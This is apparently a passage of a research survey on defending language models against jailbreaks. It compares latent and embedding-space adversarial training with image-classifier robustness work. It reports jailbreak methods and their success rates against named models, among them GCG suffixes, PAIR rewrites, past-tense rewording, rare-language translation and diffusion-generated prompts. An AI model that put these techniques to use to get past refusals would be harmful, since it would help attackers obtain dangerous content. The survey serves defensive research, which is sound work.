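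AttentionSwitch involves no search for a worst case, so it isn't adversarial training either. Its results support the idea that a small change inside a language model can protect it against many kinds of prompt. They provide no direct evidence that training against perturbations, as in LAT or CAT, would do the same. In a control experiment by Xhonneux and colleagues, fine-tuning without perturbations achieved nothing, which suggests that the two approaches work differently.

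The main test used prompts that were not adapted to the defense. Obidov and colleagues ran a separate test in which GCG optimized its suffixes against the defended model and PAIR rewrote its prompts based on that model's answers. For the version trained on plain requests, rejection of GCG fell from 95.6% to 88.9%, and rejection of PAIR fell from 93.8% to 81.5%, which roughly tripled PAIR's success rate. The defense still helped on average, but it made little difference against PAIR for Llama-3.1-8B, where the defended model rejected 78.3% of the adapted prompts and the undefended model rejected 71.5%.

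## The view that jailbreaks are a different problem

AttentionSwitch got most of its protection from 15 plainly worded harmful requests paired with refusals. Nobody has made an image classifier robust to warping by training it on 15 ordinary photographs, so the two problems may have less in common than their shared vocabulary suggests. If so, the failure of noise-trained classifiers against warping and the partial success of PAT are both weak evidence about whether LAT or CAT will work against role-play.

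Most of the arguments come from two position papers from February 2025. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025), which Carlini co-authored, and *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten et al., 2025) compare the two fields point by point. Both papers present language models as the harder case, but some of the differences they describe could help a defender.

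### No fixed label and no small change

An attack on an image classifier has to leave the image's correct label unchanged, which is the main reason researchers limit how much the attack can alter the image. Rando and colleagues point out that jailbreaks need no such limit, because instructions for building a bomb are harmful whatever prompt produced them. The attacker can discard the original request and write anything, at any length.

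Schwinn and colleagues make the contrast precise by writing the usual measure of robustness at an input $x$ as

$$\max_{\tilde x\in C(x)}\;d\big(f(x),f(\tilde x)\big)$$

where $C(x)$ is the set of altered inputs the attacker may use and $d$ measures how much the model's output changes. For a classifier, $C(x)$ could be all images within an $L_\infty$ budget of 8, and $d$ could be 1 if the label changes and 0 if it doesn't. Researchers have no agreed version of either for language models.

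The formula also measures the wrong thing for jailbreaks. A model's output can change under attack and still be safe, as when it refuses in different words. A model that gives bomb-making instructions with or without the attack would count as perfectly stable. Schwinn et al. describe a real case of this confusion. Some benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a successful attack, but some developers never trained their models to avoid it. Those models fail even when nobody attacks them, so the overall score mixes robustness with the developer's choice of rules.

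The bound in CAT mainly keeps the training search manageable, and doesn't describe what a person typing prompts can do. Rando and colleagues list adversarial training in a model's latent space among the defenses whose security nobody can analyze formally.

The lack of a definition of harm also makes attacks and defenses hard to evaluate. Early jailbreak studies searched the model's answer for particular phrases, and later ones asked another language model to judge it. An attack may fool the judge as well as the target. A defense could run the same judge on its own answers and block any the judge flags as harmful. It would then get a perfect score even if the judge missed many harmful answers. It is also unclear what counts as an attack. For example, a user who asks a model to repeat a harmful passage gets harmful text back, but this reveals no weakness worth fixing.

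Testers of language models also lack a check that testers of image classifiers have. An attacker who can change an image without limit always succeeds, so if a defense appears to withstand such an attack, the test must be flawed. Automated attacks on language models often fell well short of 100% success even against undefended models, and skilled people did better than the algorithms. A low attack success rate may therefore reflect a weak attack, and giving the attack more freedom won't necessarily reveal the problem.

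### Differences that could help a defender

The most important difference is that a language model can refuse. It can give the same refusal to every harmful request, however the attacker words it, while a classifier has no answer that is right for every picture. Rando and colleagues attribute this view to some researchers. A classifier must call guacamole "guacamole" and never call a cat "guacamole", whereas a language model only has to avoid certain outputs altogether. Rando and colleagues are skeptical of the view because a user can obtain dangerous knowledge in pieces that each look harmless.

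The ability to refuse is also a smaller advantage than it looks, since a model that refuses everything is useless. The model still has to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, which is a classification problem that attackers can target. The remaining advantage is that a language model can refuse when it is unsure, at the risk of inconveniencing an honest user, whereas an image classifier still has to choose a label.

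The other advantage is that a filter can recognize a language model's harmful answer from the text alone. It can block a recipe for explosives whatever the prompt looked like, whereas the label "guacamole" doesn't show that a classifier has mislabeled a cat. Schwinn and colleagues cite strong results for filters on both prompts and answers. Rando and colleagues reply that detectors of adversarial images also looked promising until stronger attacks broke them.

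Attackers of language models have more freedom than attackers of image classifiers, and testers have less information to work with, but defenders can fall back on a safe answer and have a second chance to catch mistakes. The image results are still relevant despite these differences. Rando and colleagues themselves argue that if researchers can't solve small, well-defined problems, they have little hope of solving the larger one.

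### Past-tense and translated requests

Some of the simplest jailbreaks don't resemble adversarial examples. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, had a language model reword 100 harmful requests as questions about the past. They allowed 20 rewordings per request and counted the attack as successful if any of them worked. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent, as judged by GPT-4, for these questions and for questions about the future.

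| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0 | 27 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 53 | 5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 74 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 88 | 61 |
| o1-preview | 2 | 78 | 56 |
| R2D2 | 23 | 98 | 94 |

A single past-tense rewording got GPT-4o to comply with 57% of the requests. Under a different judge, GPT-4o's past-tense attack success rate was 65% instead of 88%, and many of o1-preview's answers were too general to help an attacker much. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current models.

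R2D2 was trained on GCG suffixes but was still vulnerable to a change of tense. GPT-4o shows the same pattern without adversarial training. GCG suffixes optimized on another model worked on it only 1% of the time, compared with 47% for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the much simpler change of tense still worked.

The failure was easy to fix once someone had found it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on the other 50. When these examples made up 2% of the training mix, the attack success rate fell from 74% to 24%. At 5%, the rate fell to zero, though the model also refused more harmless requests.

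"Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?" suggests that the original refusal training lacked past-tense examples. It also offers a guess about why refusal training in English seemed to carry over to other languages but not to other tenses: models may represent the same idea similarly in different languages, but represent past and present differently.

Later results on translation complicate that guess. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages common on the web, such as English and Japanese, and 43.9% in rare ones, such as Yoruba and Khmer. *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for West African languages, reports a similar drop, from about 90% in English to between 35% and 55% in four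 of them. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports a smaller gap, with safeguards only slightly weaker outside English, though protection against jailbreaks was the weakest of them.

Aziz and colleagues then used the common languages to compute a harmfulness direction inside the models, much as Yu and colleagues had computed their refusal direction. They scored prompts in rare languages along this direction, and in most of the languages a harmful prompt outscored a harmless one more than 85% of the time. The models had represented the harm, but harmful prompts scored lower overall than in the common languages, so fewer reached the level at which the models refuse. The researchers fitted a small classifier using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each rare language. They used it to decide when to strengthen the direction and when to remove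 it, which widened the gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests from about 34 percentage points to 54.5.

A language model can detect that a request is harmful and still answer it. This kind of failure has no obvious counterpart in image classification, where the model only names the object. The similar representations across languages were evidently not enough to produce a refusal, so a shared representation doesn't guarantee that a defense will transfer.

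### Two ways that training can fall short

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), two of whom had also worked on CAT, developed a theory and a defense from observations like these. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, they argue that adversarial training for language models has focused on one source of error and neglected another.

Their starting point is the average worst-case loss over natural language:

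$$R_{\text{pop}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L\big(p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

Here $q$ is the distribution of prompts $x$ and answers $y$ in natural text, and $\Delta$ is the set of allowed perturbations to the prompt's embeddings. A trainer can't average over all of natural language, so they use a finite dataset. Training can fall short because the search misses the worst $\delta$ around a given prompt, or because the dataset lacks a kind of prompt that users will send. CAT and LAT address the first problem. A past-tense question is an example of the second, because it is an ordinary prompt that the dataset left out.

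In vision, new inputs under a known attack are usually easier to handle than attacks outside the trained threat model. Hu and colleagues treat many simple jailbreaks as new inputs, and in their view these become the harder case because language is so varied. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training photographs for each of its ten classes, while their training data started from 100 harmful behaviors, each of which people could request in countless ways.

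Hu and colleagues use the same idea to distinguish data-specific prompts from model-specific ones. Let $\tilde q(x)$ be the probability of a prompt $x$ among natural exchanges that contain a harmful answer, and let $\tilde p_\theta(x)$ be the same probability under a particular model. A data-specific prompt has a high $\tilde q(x)$. Since most models learn from much the same text, their values of $\tilde p_\theta(x)$ are similar, and a data-specific prompt that works on one model tends to work on others. A model-specific prompt, such as one with a GCG suffix, is much more likely to get a harmful answer from one model than we would expect from $\tilde q(x)$, and it usually fails on other models.

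They tested this by attacking Llama-3-8B and sending the successful prompts to five other models, including two with defenses. Fluent prompts from a diffusion language model were more varied than GCG suffixes or randomly scrambled requests, and transferred far better. But the distinction depends on $q$, which nobody can observe, and some attacks are hard to classify. For example, long role-play jailbreaks written by people often work on several models, yet few ordinary users would write one.

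### Training on prompts written backward from harmful answers

Hu and colleagues' defense, distributional adversarial training (DAT), widens the set of training prompts and then applies CAT to each one.

An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it is good at generating an answer for a given prompt but not the reverse. A diffusion language model fills in missing tokens anywhere in a text, so it can also generate prompts that might have preceded a given answer.

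DAT uses this to expand HarmBench's training set. For each of the 100 behaviors, the diffusion model LLaDA-8B writes 1,000 candidate prompts to go with a harmful answer. The researchers try every candidate on the model they want to protect, have an automated judge score the answers, and keep the 16 most effective prompts for each behavior, or 1,600 in all.

Next comes CAT's attack on the embeddings, which takes 20 gradient steps for Llama-3-8B. Hu and colleagues set no practical limit on the size of the perturbation, so only the number of steps restrains it. The full objective, which the trainer minimizes, is

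$$\mathbb{E}_{y,\;x\sim p_{\text{diff}}(x\mid y)}\Big[\max_{\delta}\big(\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)-\log p_\theta(y_r\mid x+\delta)\big)\Big]+\lambda K$$

where $y$ is a harmful answer, $y_r$ is the refusal and $p_{\text{diff}}$ is the diffusion model's distribution of prompts. The last term, $K$, measures how far the model's predictions on ordinary conversations have moved from those of the original model, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

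### What the bound covers

A theorem supports the use of generated prompts. Let $R_{\text{diff}}$ be the average worst-case loss when the diffusion model supplies the prompts, and restrict $R_{\text{pop}}$ to harmful answers. Suppose that the loss always lies between $-M$ and $M$. Suppose also that, averaged over harmful answers, the total variation distance between the generated prompts and the natural ones is at most $\varepsilon$. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of prompts. Then

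$$|R_{\text{pop}}-R_{\text{diff}}|\le 2M\varepsilon$$

If a quantity lies between $-M$ and $M$, switching from one distribution to another changes its average by at most $2M$ times the distance between the two distributions. Applying this bound to each harmful answer separately and then averaging over the answers proves the theorem.

For example, suppose people phrase a certain request as a command 60% of the time and as a past-tense question 40% of the time, while the generator produces 90% commands and 10% past-tense questions. The distance is 0.3. With $M=5$, the two average losses can differ by at most 3. They differ by exactly 3 if the model has the lowest possible loss, $-5$, on commands and the highest possible loss, $5$, on past-tense questions. The true average is then $-1$, but the trainer measures $-4$.

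The theorem is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is well below 1, because any two averages between $-M$ and $M$ differ by at most $2M$ anyway. Measuring $\varepsilon$ would require the true distribution of harmful prompts, and Hu and colleagues don't estimate $\varepsilon$. If the generator rarely writes in Yoruba, for instance, the theorem doesn't rule out a large loss on Yoruba prompts that goes unnoticed in training.

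The training procedure also departs from the theorem, which covers everything the generator might write. DAT trains on the 16 most effective of 1,000 samples, and only for 100 behaviors.

A more basic limitation is that the theorem concerns an average over prompts. A prompt that makes up one in a million harmful requests hardly affects the average, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time. The search over $\delta$ is meant to cover the worst case near each prompt, but the theorem does not cover a rare prompt far from all of them.

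### Results on Llama-3-8B

Hu and colleagues tested the defenses on 100 harmful behaviors from JailbreakBench, a different benchmark from the one used in training. Besides GCG and PAIR, they tried 1,000 randomly scrambled versions of each request, 1,000 repetitions of the plain request, and prompts from the diffusion model. An attack succeeded if any of its attempts produced an answer that the judge scored above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the ASR in percent.

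| Defense | GCG | PAIR | Scrambled | Plain, repeated | Diffusion prompts | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 30 | 99 | 33 | 98 | 100 |
| CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 88 |
| LAT | 9 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 94 | 94 |
| Circuit breakers | 3 | 9 | 56 | 13 | 92 | 94 |
| MixAT | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 77 | 77 |
| Generated prompts only | 20 | 13 | 88 | 4 | 23 | 88 |
| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 36 |

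Most attacks rarely succeeded against the earlier defenses, although scrambled requests often got past circuit breakers. But the diffusion prompts succeeded 77% to 94% of the time. The number of attempts can't explain this, because 1,000 scrambled or repeated requests almost never worked against CAT or LAT. DAT reduced the diffusion prompts' success rate to 32%, and at least one attack worked against it on 36% of the behaviors. On the larger Qwen2.5-14B, the two figures were 14% and 18% with DAT, compared with 92% and 93% with CAT.

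This is a serious failure of CAT and LAT against an attack they hadn't trained on. Someone who thinks robustness is limited to the attacks used in training would have predicted it, and would see no need for a separate theory about the coverage of language. If coverage was the problem, DAT's training on varied prompts should also protect the model from fluent prompts from other sources, whereas if robustness is limited to the training attacks, the gain should be largely confined to prompts from this generator.

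Some evidence comes from the model trained on generated prompts without embedding perturbations. It did slightly better than DAT against diffusion prompts, which worked 23% of the time, but scrambled requests still worked 88% of the time, compared with 99% with no defense. Training on varied, fluent prompts therefore gave little protection against random spelling and word order. CAT, which perturbs the embeddings, did protect against scrambled requests, even though it wasn't trained on any. Hu and colleagues conclude that a model needs both kinds of training.

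As the number of generated prompts per behavior rose from 1 to 16, the success rate of the diffusion attack fell from 54% to 22%. The rate in the main table is 32% for 16 prompts, so differences in settings or between runs may change the rate by around ten points. The overall decline is much larger, which supports the claim that more varied prompts help.

Another experiment compared training on the 16 most effective prompts per behavior with training on the 16 least effective of the same 1,000. The attack succeeded 22% of the time after training on the most effective prompts and 61% after training on the least effective, which is worse than the 54% after training on a single effective prompt. Hu and colleagues take this to mean that training prompts must come from the part of natural language that leads to harmful answers.

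A simpler explanation is that the least effective prompts failed even against the undefended model, so it had little to learn from them. Choosing the best 16 of 1,000 is also an adversarial search that uses the model DAT is meant to protect. Some of the benefit may come from training on a stronger attack, as in vision, rather than from better coverage of ordinary language.

### An attack that DAT had already seen

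The diffusion attack was unforeseen for CAT, LAT, circuit breakers and MixAT, but not for DAT. DAT's training prompts and the test prompts came from the same method, which three of the researchers had helped introduce the year before. The harmful behaviors came from different benchmarks, so DAT had to generalize to new requests but not to a new way of writing them. On the other four attacks, DAT did about as well as CAT, so nearly all of its advantage in the last column comes from the diffusion attack.

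A defender of DAT could answer that the generator isn't an attack in the usual sense. If its prompts are a fair sample of how people ask for harmful things, then training and testing on the same distribution is ordinary good practice, and the low ASR should hold for real users. But the theorem assumes that the sample is fair, and testing on prompts from the same generator doesn't check that assumption. Testing on fluent prompts from people, or from a quite different generator, would check it.

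Hu and colleagues open their paper with past-tense and translated requests as the failures to explain, so these would be the obvious attacks to test. Neither is among the five they ran. DAT may well resist both, but its results so far show only that a model can learn to resist prompts from a particular generator while remaining robust to several older attacks.

### Varied data in vision

Vision researchers have also tried adding variety to training without searching for worst cases. Gulshad and Smeulders (2021), in *Natural Perturbed Training for General Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, trained classifiers on randomly warped, partly covered, noisy or faded pictures. They set the strength of each test distortion so that an ordinary classifier lost about 10 points of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on four of the distortions lost 5.1 points under a wavy distortion it had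 never seen, and 3.6 under unseen blur. Adversarial training generalized less well. On two datasets with many similar classes, it nearly doubled the loss in accuracy under unseen warping and covering. The test distortions were mild and random, so these results are weak evidence about robustness to an attacker who optimizes the warp.

The attacks in ImageNet-UA do optimize it. Kang and colleagues tested several classifiers that had no adversarial training. AugMix, a method that trains on random mixtures of altered copies of each picture, raised a ResNet-50's mUAR from 13.2 to 23.2. Training a larger network, ResNeXt-101, on about a billion extra images raised its score from 13.4 to 19.0. Neither network lost accuracy on unmodified pictures. AugMix even raised the score against fog from 15.8 to 28.6, though $L_2$ adversarial training had done little there.

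Randomly altering the training images therefore improved robustness more than a thousandfold increase in data did, but much less than adversarial training. The best $L_2$-trained network had an mUAR of 50.7, although Kang and colleagues trained it separately, on 100 classes, so the comparison is rough. Against the JPEG attack, AugMix left the score at 1.8, and the billion images raised it only to 1.9. After training on generated prompts alone, Llama-3-8B had a similar weakness, and scrambled requests still got through 88% of the time.

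## Whether a distance inside the network covers attacks of different kinds

Varied training data helps, but a developer still has to decide what variation to include. Laidlaw and colleagues designed PAT to avoid that decision by searching all changes within a distance measured inside a network. Whether LAT and CAT can cover as broad a range of attacks depends on why PAT worked and whether language models have anything equivalent.

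### Why one bound can include several attacks

Suppose one row of a picture has the pixel values 0, 0, 0, 255, 255, 255, a sharp edge between black and white. Shifting the row one pixel to the right gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 255, 255. Few people would notice, but one value has changed by 255, the largest $L_\infty$ change possible. Noise that changes every value by up to 4 is also hard to notice, but its $L_\infty$ norm is at most 4. An $L_\infty$ budget large enough for the shift would let the attacker replace the whole picture.

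LPIPS treats the two changes more alike because it compares patterns of filter responses. A filter that responds to vertical edges still responds to this edge after it slides. In later layers, where each position summarizes a large patch of the picture, the response may hardly change.

Laidlaw and colleagues checked this on ImageNet-100 using their five test attacks. The pixel distances between attacked and original images differed enormously across attacks, while the LPIPS distances were similar. One moderate LPIPS bound could therefore include most of the changes the five attacks make, without including the very heavy noise that ruins training.

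They also tested whether LPIPS agrees with human vision. Participants saw a photograph and an attacked version of it for one second each, with a quarter-second blank screen in between, and said whether the two were the same. They collected about 14,000 judgments on 2,800 pairs, covering the five attacks and the two perceptual ones, PPGD and LPA, at three sizes each. When the two images were identical, participants called them different 4.1% of the time.

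The share of pairs that people called different had a correlation of 0.94 with LPIPS distance computed with AlexNet. This correlation compares averages for at most 21 attacks, so it is only weak evidence of how well LPIPS ranks individual images. Even distances from an untrained network matched human judgments better than $L_2$ did, so some of the advantage may come from comparing local patterns rather than from what the network learned.

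The attacks in the ImageNet-100 accuracy tests were only roughly matched in visibility. People noticed 11% of the $L_\infty$ changes and 17% of the warps, but 42% of the recolorings. They also noticed 27% of LPA's changes and only 9% of PPGD's, although both attacks had the same LPIPS bound of 0.5. PPGD may have stayed further below that bound, or LPA, which searches harder, may find images that look more different to people than their LPIPS distance suggests.

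### Coverage and extrapolation

PAT trained on none of the five test attacks, so they were unforeseen in Kang and colleagues' sense. But most of the altered images these attacks produce lie inside the set that PAT searched during training, so the attacks were mostly not unforeseen in Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal's sense. PAT's results are therefore evidence that a well-chosen set already includes many attacks, not that robustness extends to changes outside the set.

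On CIFAR-10, lowering the training bound by a fifth removed most of PAT's protection against warping, which supports this reading. A network that had become robust to warping in general should not have lost so much from such a small change.

The average CIFAR-10 test attack exceeded PAT's nominal bound, so PAT did extrapolate somewhat to larger attacks. But some training images also exceeded the bound, so the true gap in size between training and test attacks was probably smaller than the nominal one.

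Laidlaw and colleagues also cite the overlap between the sets of images on which different attacks fool a classifier. LPA succeeded on nearly all the images that were vulnerable to $L_2$ noise or warping, whereas those two groups only partly overlapped. This is weaker evidence than the distances. LPA at its medium size fooled a classifier trained against it on 98.4% of images, and the images fooled by such a strong attack will overlap with those fooled by almost any other. An image can also be vulnerable to both LPA and warping even if the warped version lies outside the LPIPS bound.

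Coverage is still useful because it lets a defender predict where the defense will fail. For example, patch attacks, which paste a visible sticker onto the picture, lie outside PAT's bound.

### The same test for a language model

The equivalent question for LAT is how far a jailbreak moves the model's hidden state. Let $x$ be a plain harmful request, $x'$ a jailbreak version of it, and $f$ the layers below the one that LAT perturbs. The latent shift is

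$$\Delta=f(x')-f(x)$$

and training with a bound of $\varepsilon$ covers the jailbreak if $\|\Delta\|_2\le\varepsilon$.

Suppose a layer has only two activations and the bound is 1. The plain request produces (2, 1), and a past-tense version produces (2.3, 1.4). The shift is (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5. This is within the bound, so LAT's search could reach the jailbreak's hidden state from the plain request. If training makes the model refuse everywhere within the bound, it will also refuse the past-tense version, even though nobody wrote one for training.

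A role-play version produces (5, 5), a shift of length 5. Raising the bound to 5 would cover it, but would also cover (−2, −2), which might be the state for a harmless question. The model would then learn to refuse that question too. Pixel distances cause the same difficulty in vision, where a bound large enough to cover one attack also includes changes that the model should respond to.

An attack outside the bound can still fail. If the model refuses whenever the first activation is above 1, it refuses the role-play version despite the long shift. A rewording that produces (0.9, 1) gets an answer even though its shift is only 1.1. So direction can matter more than distance, as Yu and colleagues' work on the refusal direction also suggests. *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs* (2024) reports that successful jailbreaks moved harmful prompts farther toward harmless ones than failed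 jailbreaks did, though one model, gemma-7b, partly departed from this pattern.

### Prompts have different lengths

A real prompt has a hidden state for every token, which the example leaves out. LAT and CAT perturb these position by position, so the shift defined above doesn't exist for a jailbreak with more tokens than the original request. Adding a 20-token suffix to a request of $n$ tokens gives it $n+20$ embeddings, so the result is outside CAT's allowed set however large the bound.

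Smaller edits can cause the same mismatch. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes that changing characters in a prompt will probably change the number of tokens. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) derives a robustness guarantee from distances between embeddings, but the guarantee mainly applies to edits such as swapping one token for a similar one. Random capitalization can split the text into quite different tokens and move the prompt beyond the distance the guarantee covers.

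Even swapping one token for another usually changes the embedding by more than the bounds that researchers train with. The largest bound CAT usually uses is 10% of the average embedding's size. Two embeddings of average size that far apart have a cosine similarity of 0.995, so they point in almost the same direction. Few pairs of different tokens are likely to be that close.

Measurements on other models agree. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) computed the $L_\infty$ distance from each of the 30,522 token embeddings in BERT-tiny, a very small language model, to its nearest neighbor. The median distance was 0.106. The minimum was 0.030, which is 30 times the smallest perturbation the paper studied. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) perturbed embeddings by up to 0.1 and found that the closest token to each perturbed embedding was still the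 original one.

*Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) compared its bound with the distances between words and their misspellings, synonyms and antonyms. In a toy model, the bound was well below the average distance between a word and the same word with one letter missing. The comparison is limited because replacing a word makes a large change at one position, while an embedding attack can make small changes at all of them.

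CAT nevertheless reduced the success of GCG suffixes, AutoDAN prompts and PAIR's rewrites, none of which are in its training set. Coverage at the embedding layer can't explain this. Xhonneux and colleagues rightly say that robustness to embedding attacks can "extrapolate" to attacks on text. PAT's main results don't demonstrate such extrapolation. The drawback of relying on extrapolation is that a defender can't use a distance to check whether a new jailbreak is covered.

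The trained set might still cover jailbreaks deeper in the network. A small change to the embeddings can grow as it passes through the layers, and the resulting state may resemble the one that a jailbreak produces. If so, the trained set is wider than it looks from the embeddings alone.

### Measured shifts

Researchers comparing prompts of different lengths have to reduce each prompt to a single vector. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) uses two methods, taking the activations at the end of the instruction and averaging activations over all tokens. Both methods lose information. The model can attend to every position in the prompt as it generates its answer, so two prompts with the same state at the last token can still lead to different answers.

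*Shaping the Safety Boundaries* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2024) compared last-token activations for more than 30,000 harmless, harmful and jailbreak prompts in Vicuna-7B, an open-weight chat model. The jailbreaks came from seven methods, including GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and ASCII art. Fewer than 40% of the jailbreak activations fell inside the region occupied by plain harmful prompts, so training on plain requests without perturbations would miss many of the states that jailbreaks produce. The methods shifted activations in similar ways, with the largest shifts in the early and middle layers, which gives some support to the idea that one defense could cover several attacks.

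Earlier studies disagreed about where in the network jailbreaks take effect. Gao and colleagues attribute this disagreement to small samples, often of about 100 prompts. Most jailbreaks looked harmless in one study's original sample, but when Gao and colleagues enlarged it, about half lined up with harmful prompts.

They then moved the activations of harmful prompts in random directions. Without a shift, the model resisted more than 99% of the prompts. Resistance fell most steeply at shift lengths of 10 to 20 in the first layer, and at greater lengths in deeper layers. The same bound therefore allows a much larger disturbance in an early layer than in a late one. These lengths can't serve directly as bounds for LAT, because an optimized shift does far more damage than a random one of the same length.

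### Choosing a bound without a human study

In vision, Laidlaw and colleagues chose AlexNet for their tests because its distances agreed best with people's judgments in the human study. No comparable study supports the distances in LAT or CAT. Judging meaning is also harder than judging appearance. Putting a request in the past tense changes its wording but not what the user is asking for, while changing one word can make a harmful request harmless.

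Because LAT is sensitive to the choice of layer, Casper and colleagues had to try several layers and look for high accuracy on both normal and attacked inputs. Neurons also differ in their usual range, so a change of 1 could be large for one neuron and trivial for another. Casper and colleagues tried a distance that adjusts for this but found no clear difference in the results.

LAT also searches some hidden states that no real input produces, whereas every point in PAT's training set is an image that an attacker could submit. In a language model, a large bound might include far fewer real jailbreaks than a smaller bound at another layer, so a developer can't judge how much a bound covers from its size alone.

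Hu and colleagues dropped the bound and limited only the number of attack steps, to have one less setting to tune. The training set then formally includes every prompt with the same number of tokens, but the search follows only one path, and a perturbation can move only so far in a fixed number of steps. Enlarging the set is not enough if the search keeps reaching the same part of it. Their CAT baseline apparently used the same settings, and the diffusion model's prompts still usually succeeded against it.

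*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* blames this narrowness on attacks that look for a single perturbation at each step. Real jailbreaks may lead a model to comply directly, play a role or answer in code, whereas LAT with a fixed target answer mostly rehearses one kind of failure. The proposed method adds several directions of equal length at an early layer and records the average shift that each one causes at a deeper layer, using a batch of harmful requests. If $c_1,\dots,c_K$ are these average shifts, the search maximizes

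$$\|[c_1,\dots,c_K]\|_*$$

This is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values of the matrix whose columns are the shifts. It is large when the shifts are long and point in different directions. Two shifts of (3, 0) give a norm of about 4.2, while (3, 0) and (0, 3) give 6. The perturbed model's answers varied more in meaning than they did with earlier methods. The search is broader within the same bound, but that doesn't establish that real jailbreaks cause the same shifts.

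### What a larger radius does in theory

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* relates a model's robustness to the embedding radius used in training. Each of the $N$ examples in its simplified prompts is a vector $x_i$ with a number $y_i$ that depends linearly on it, and the model has to predict the number for a new vector. An attacker can move each of the last $M$ vectors by up to $\rho$. If $R$ is the average worst-case error after training with an embedding radius of $\varepsilon$, then

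$$R\le O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}\right)+O(1)$$

The singular values $\sigma_i$ of the embedding matrix measure how much it stretches its input in different directions, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest. The $O$ notation hides constant factors. If the singular values stay fixed and $\sigma_{\min}$ is 1, raising $\varepsilon$ from 1 to 2 raises the denominator from 2 to 17. The first term shrinks by a factor of 8.5, but the second stays the same.

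The theorem needs strong assumptions. The model has a single layer of linear attention, which leaves out the nonlinear steps of a real transformer, and both the data and the rules come from normal distributions. Training starts from a particular form of initialization and minimizes an upper bound on the adversarial loss instead of the loss itself. The embedding can't have more dimensions than the input. The attacker changes existing examples by a limited amount and can't add new ones, whereas a GCG suffix adds tokens.

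Under the theorem's formula, the trained model can also be less accurate on prompts that nobody has altered. With one-dimensional inputs of variance 1, a very long prompt and an embedding that leaves its input unchanged, the model predicts $1/(1+\varepsilon^2)$ times the right answer. If the right answer is 10, it predicts 5 when $\varepsilon$ is 1 and 1 when $\varepsilon$ is 3. In this example, the model becomes harder to manipulate by responding less to its prompt.

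The paper's experiments on real language models keep the radius at 0.05, so they don't test how robustness changes with it. They include an attack well outside the theory, DeepInception, which hides a request inside layers of fiction. On Mistral-7B, CAT reduced DeepInception's success rate from 49.8% to 1.0%. But after CAT, an automated judge preferred the model's ordinary answers to an older model's in 15.8% of comparisons, down from 91.0%, so part of the robustness may come from a general loss of usefulness. Xhonneux and colleagues varied the radius on Gemma and found that larger values made the model more robust to GCG but less useful. The direction of this effect agrees with the theorem, but the result doesn't confirm the explanation.

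### A measurement that would settle the matter

Researchers could distinguish coverage from extrapolation by measuring how far real jailbreaks move a model's hidden states and comparing those distances with the bound used in training. For example, the LAT run in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* limited perturbations to a length of 6.0. Researchers could count how many past-tense, translated, role-play and suffix jailbreaks cause shifts smaller than 6.0 at the layers perturbed in that run, then check whether those jailbreaks fail more often after training than the ones that cause larger shifts.

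If jailbreaks inside the bound fail and those outside it succeed, LAT protects only against attacks within the bound, and a developer can estimate in advance whether a new jailbreak will succeed. If jailbreaks far outside the bound also fail, the protection extends beyond the region used in training. If jailbreaks inside the bound succeed, the search used in training missed them, as LPA's more thorough search showed for PAT.

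*Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* comes close to this measurement for models that also take images. It measures how much of each input's shift lies along a direction that jailbreaks share, divides this by the shift's total length, and compares the result with the attack success rate. If the shared direction is (1, 0), shifts of (3, 4) and (30, 40) both score 0.6, because the division removes the length. A test of coverage would need to keep the length, because that is what a training bound limits.

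When prompts differ in length, researchers need a method other than subtracting hidden states. They could search for the smallest perturbation of the plain request that makes the deeper layers respond as they do to the jailbreak. The perturbation would have to reproduce those deeper states, because many unrelated perturbations can produce a harmful answer.

In a counterpart to the human study, people would judge whether two prompts request the same thing, and researchers would check which layer's distances agree with those judgments. Two wordings of a harmful request should be closer together than a harmful request and a harmless one that uses nearly the same words. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* used ChatGPT to turn harmful questions into harmless ones while keeping most of the wording, so some of the prompts for such a study already exist.

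## Whether protection against one attack costs protection elsewhere

Training on many attacks is only useful if one model can withstand them all. In ImageNet-UA, as networks trained on strong $L_\infty$ noise became better protected against that noise, they lost protection against other attacks. The training could be flawed, or different attacks could require incompatible models. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that the models are incompatible for one very simple kind of data.

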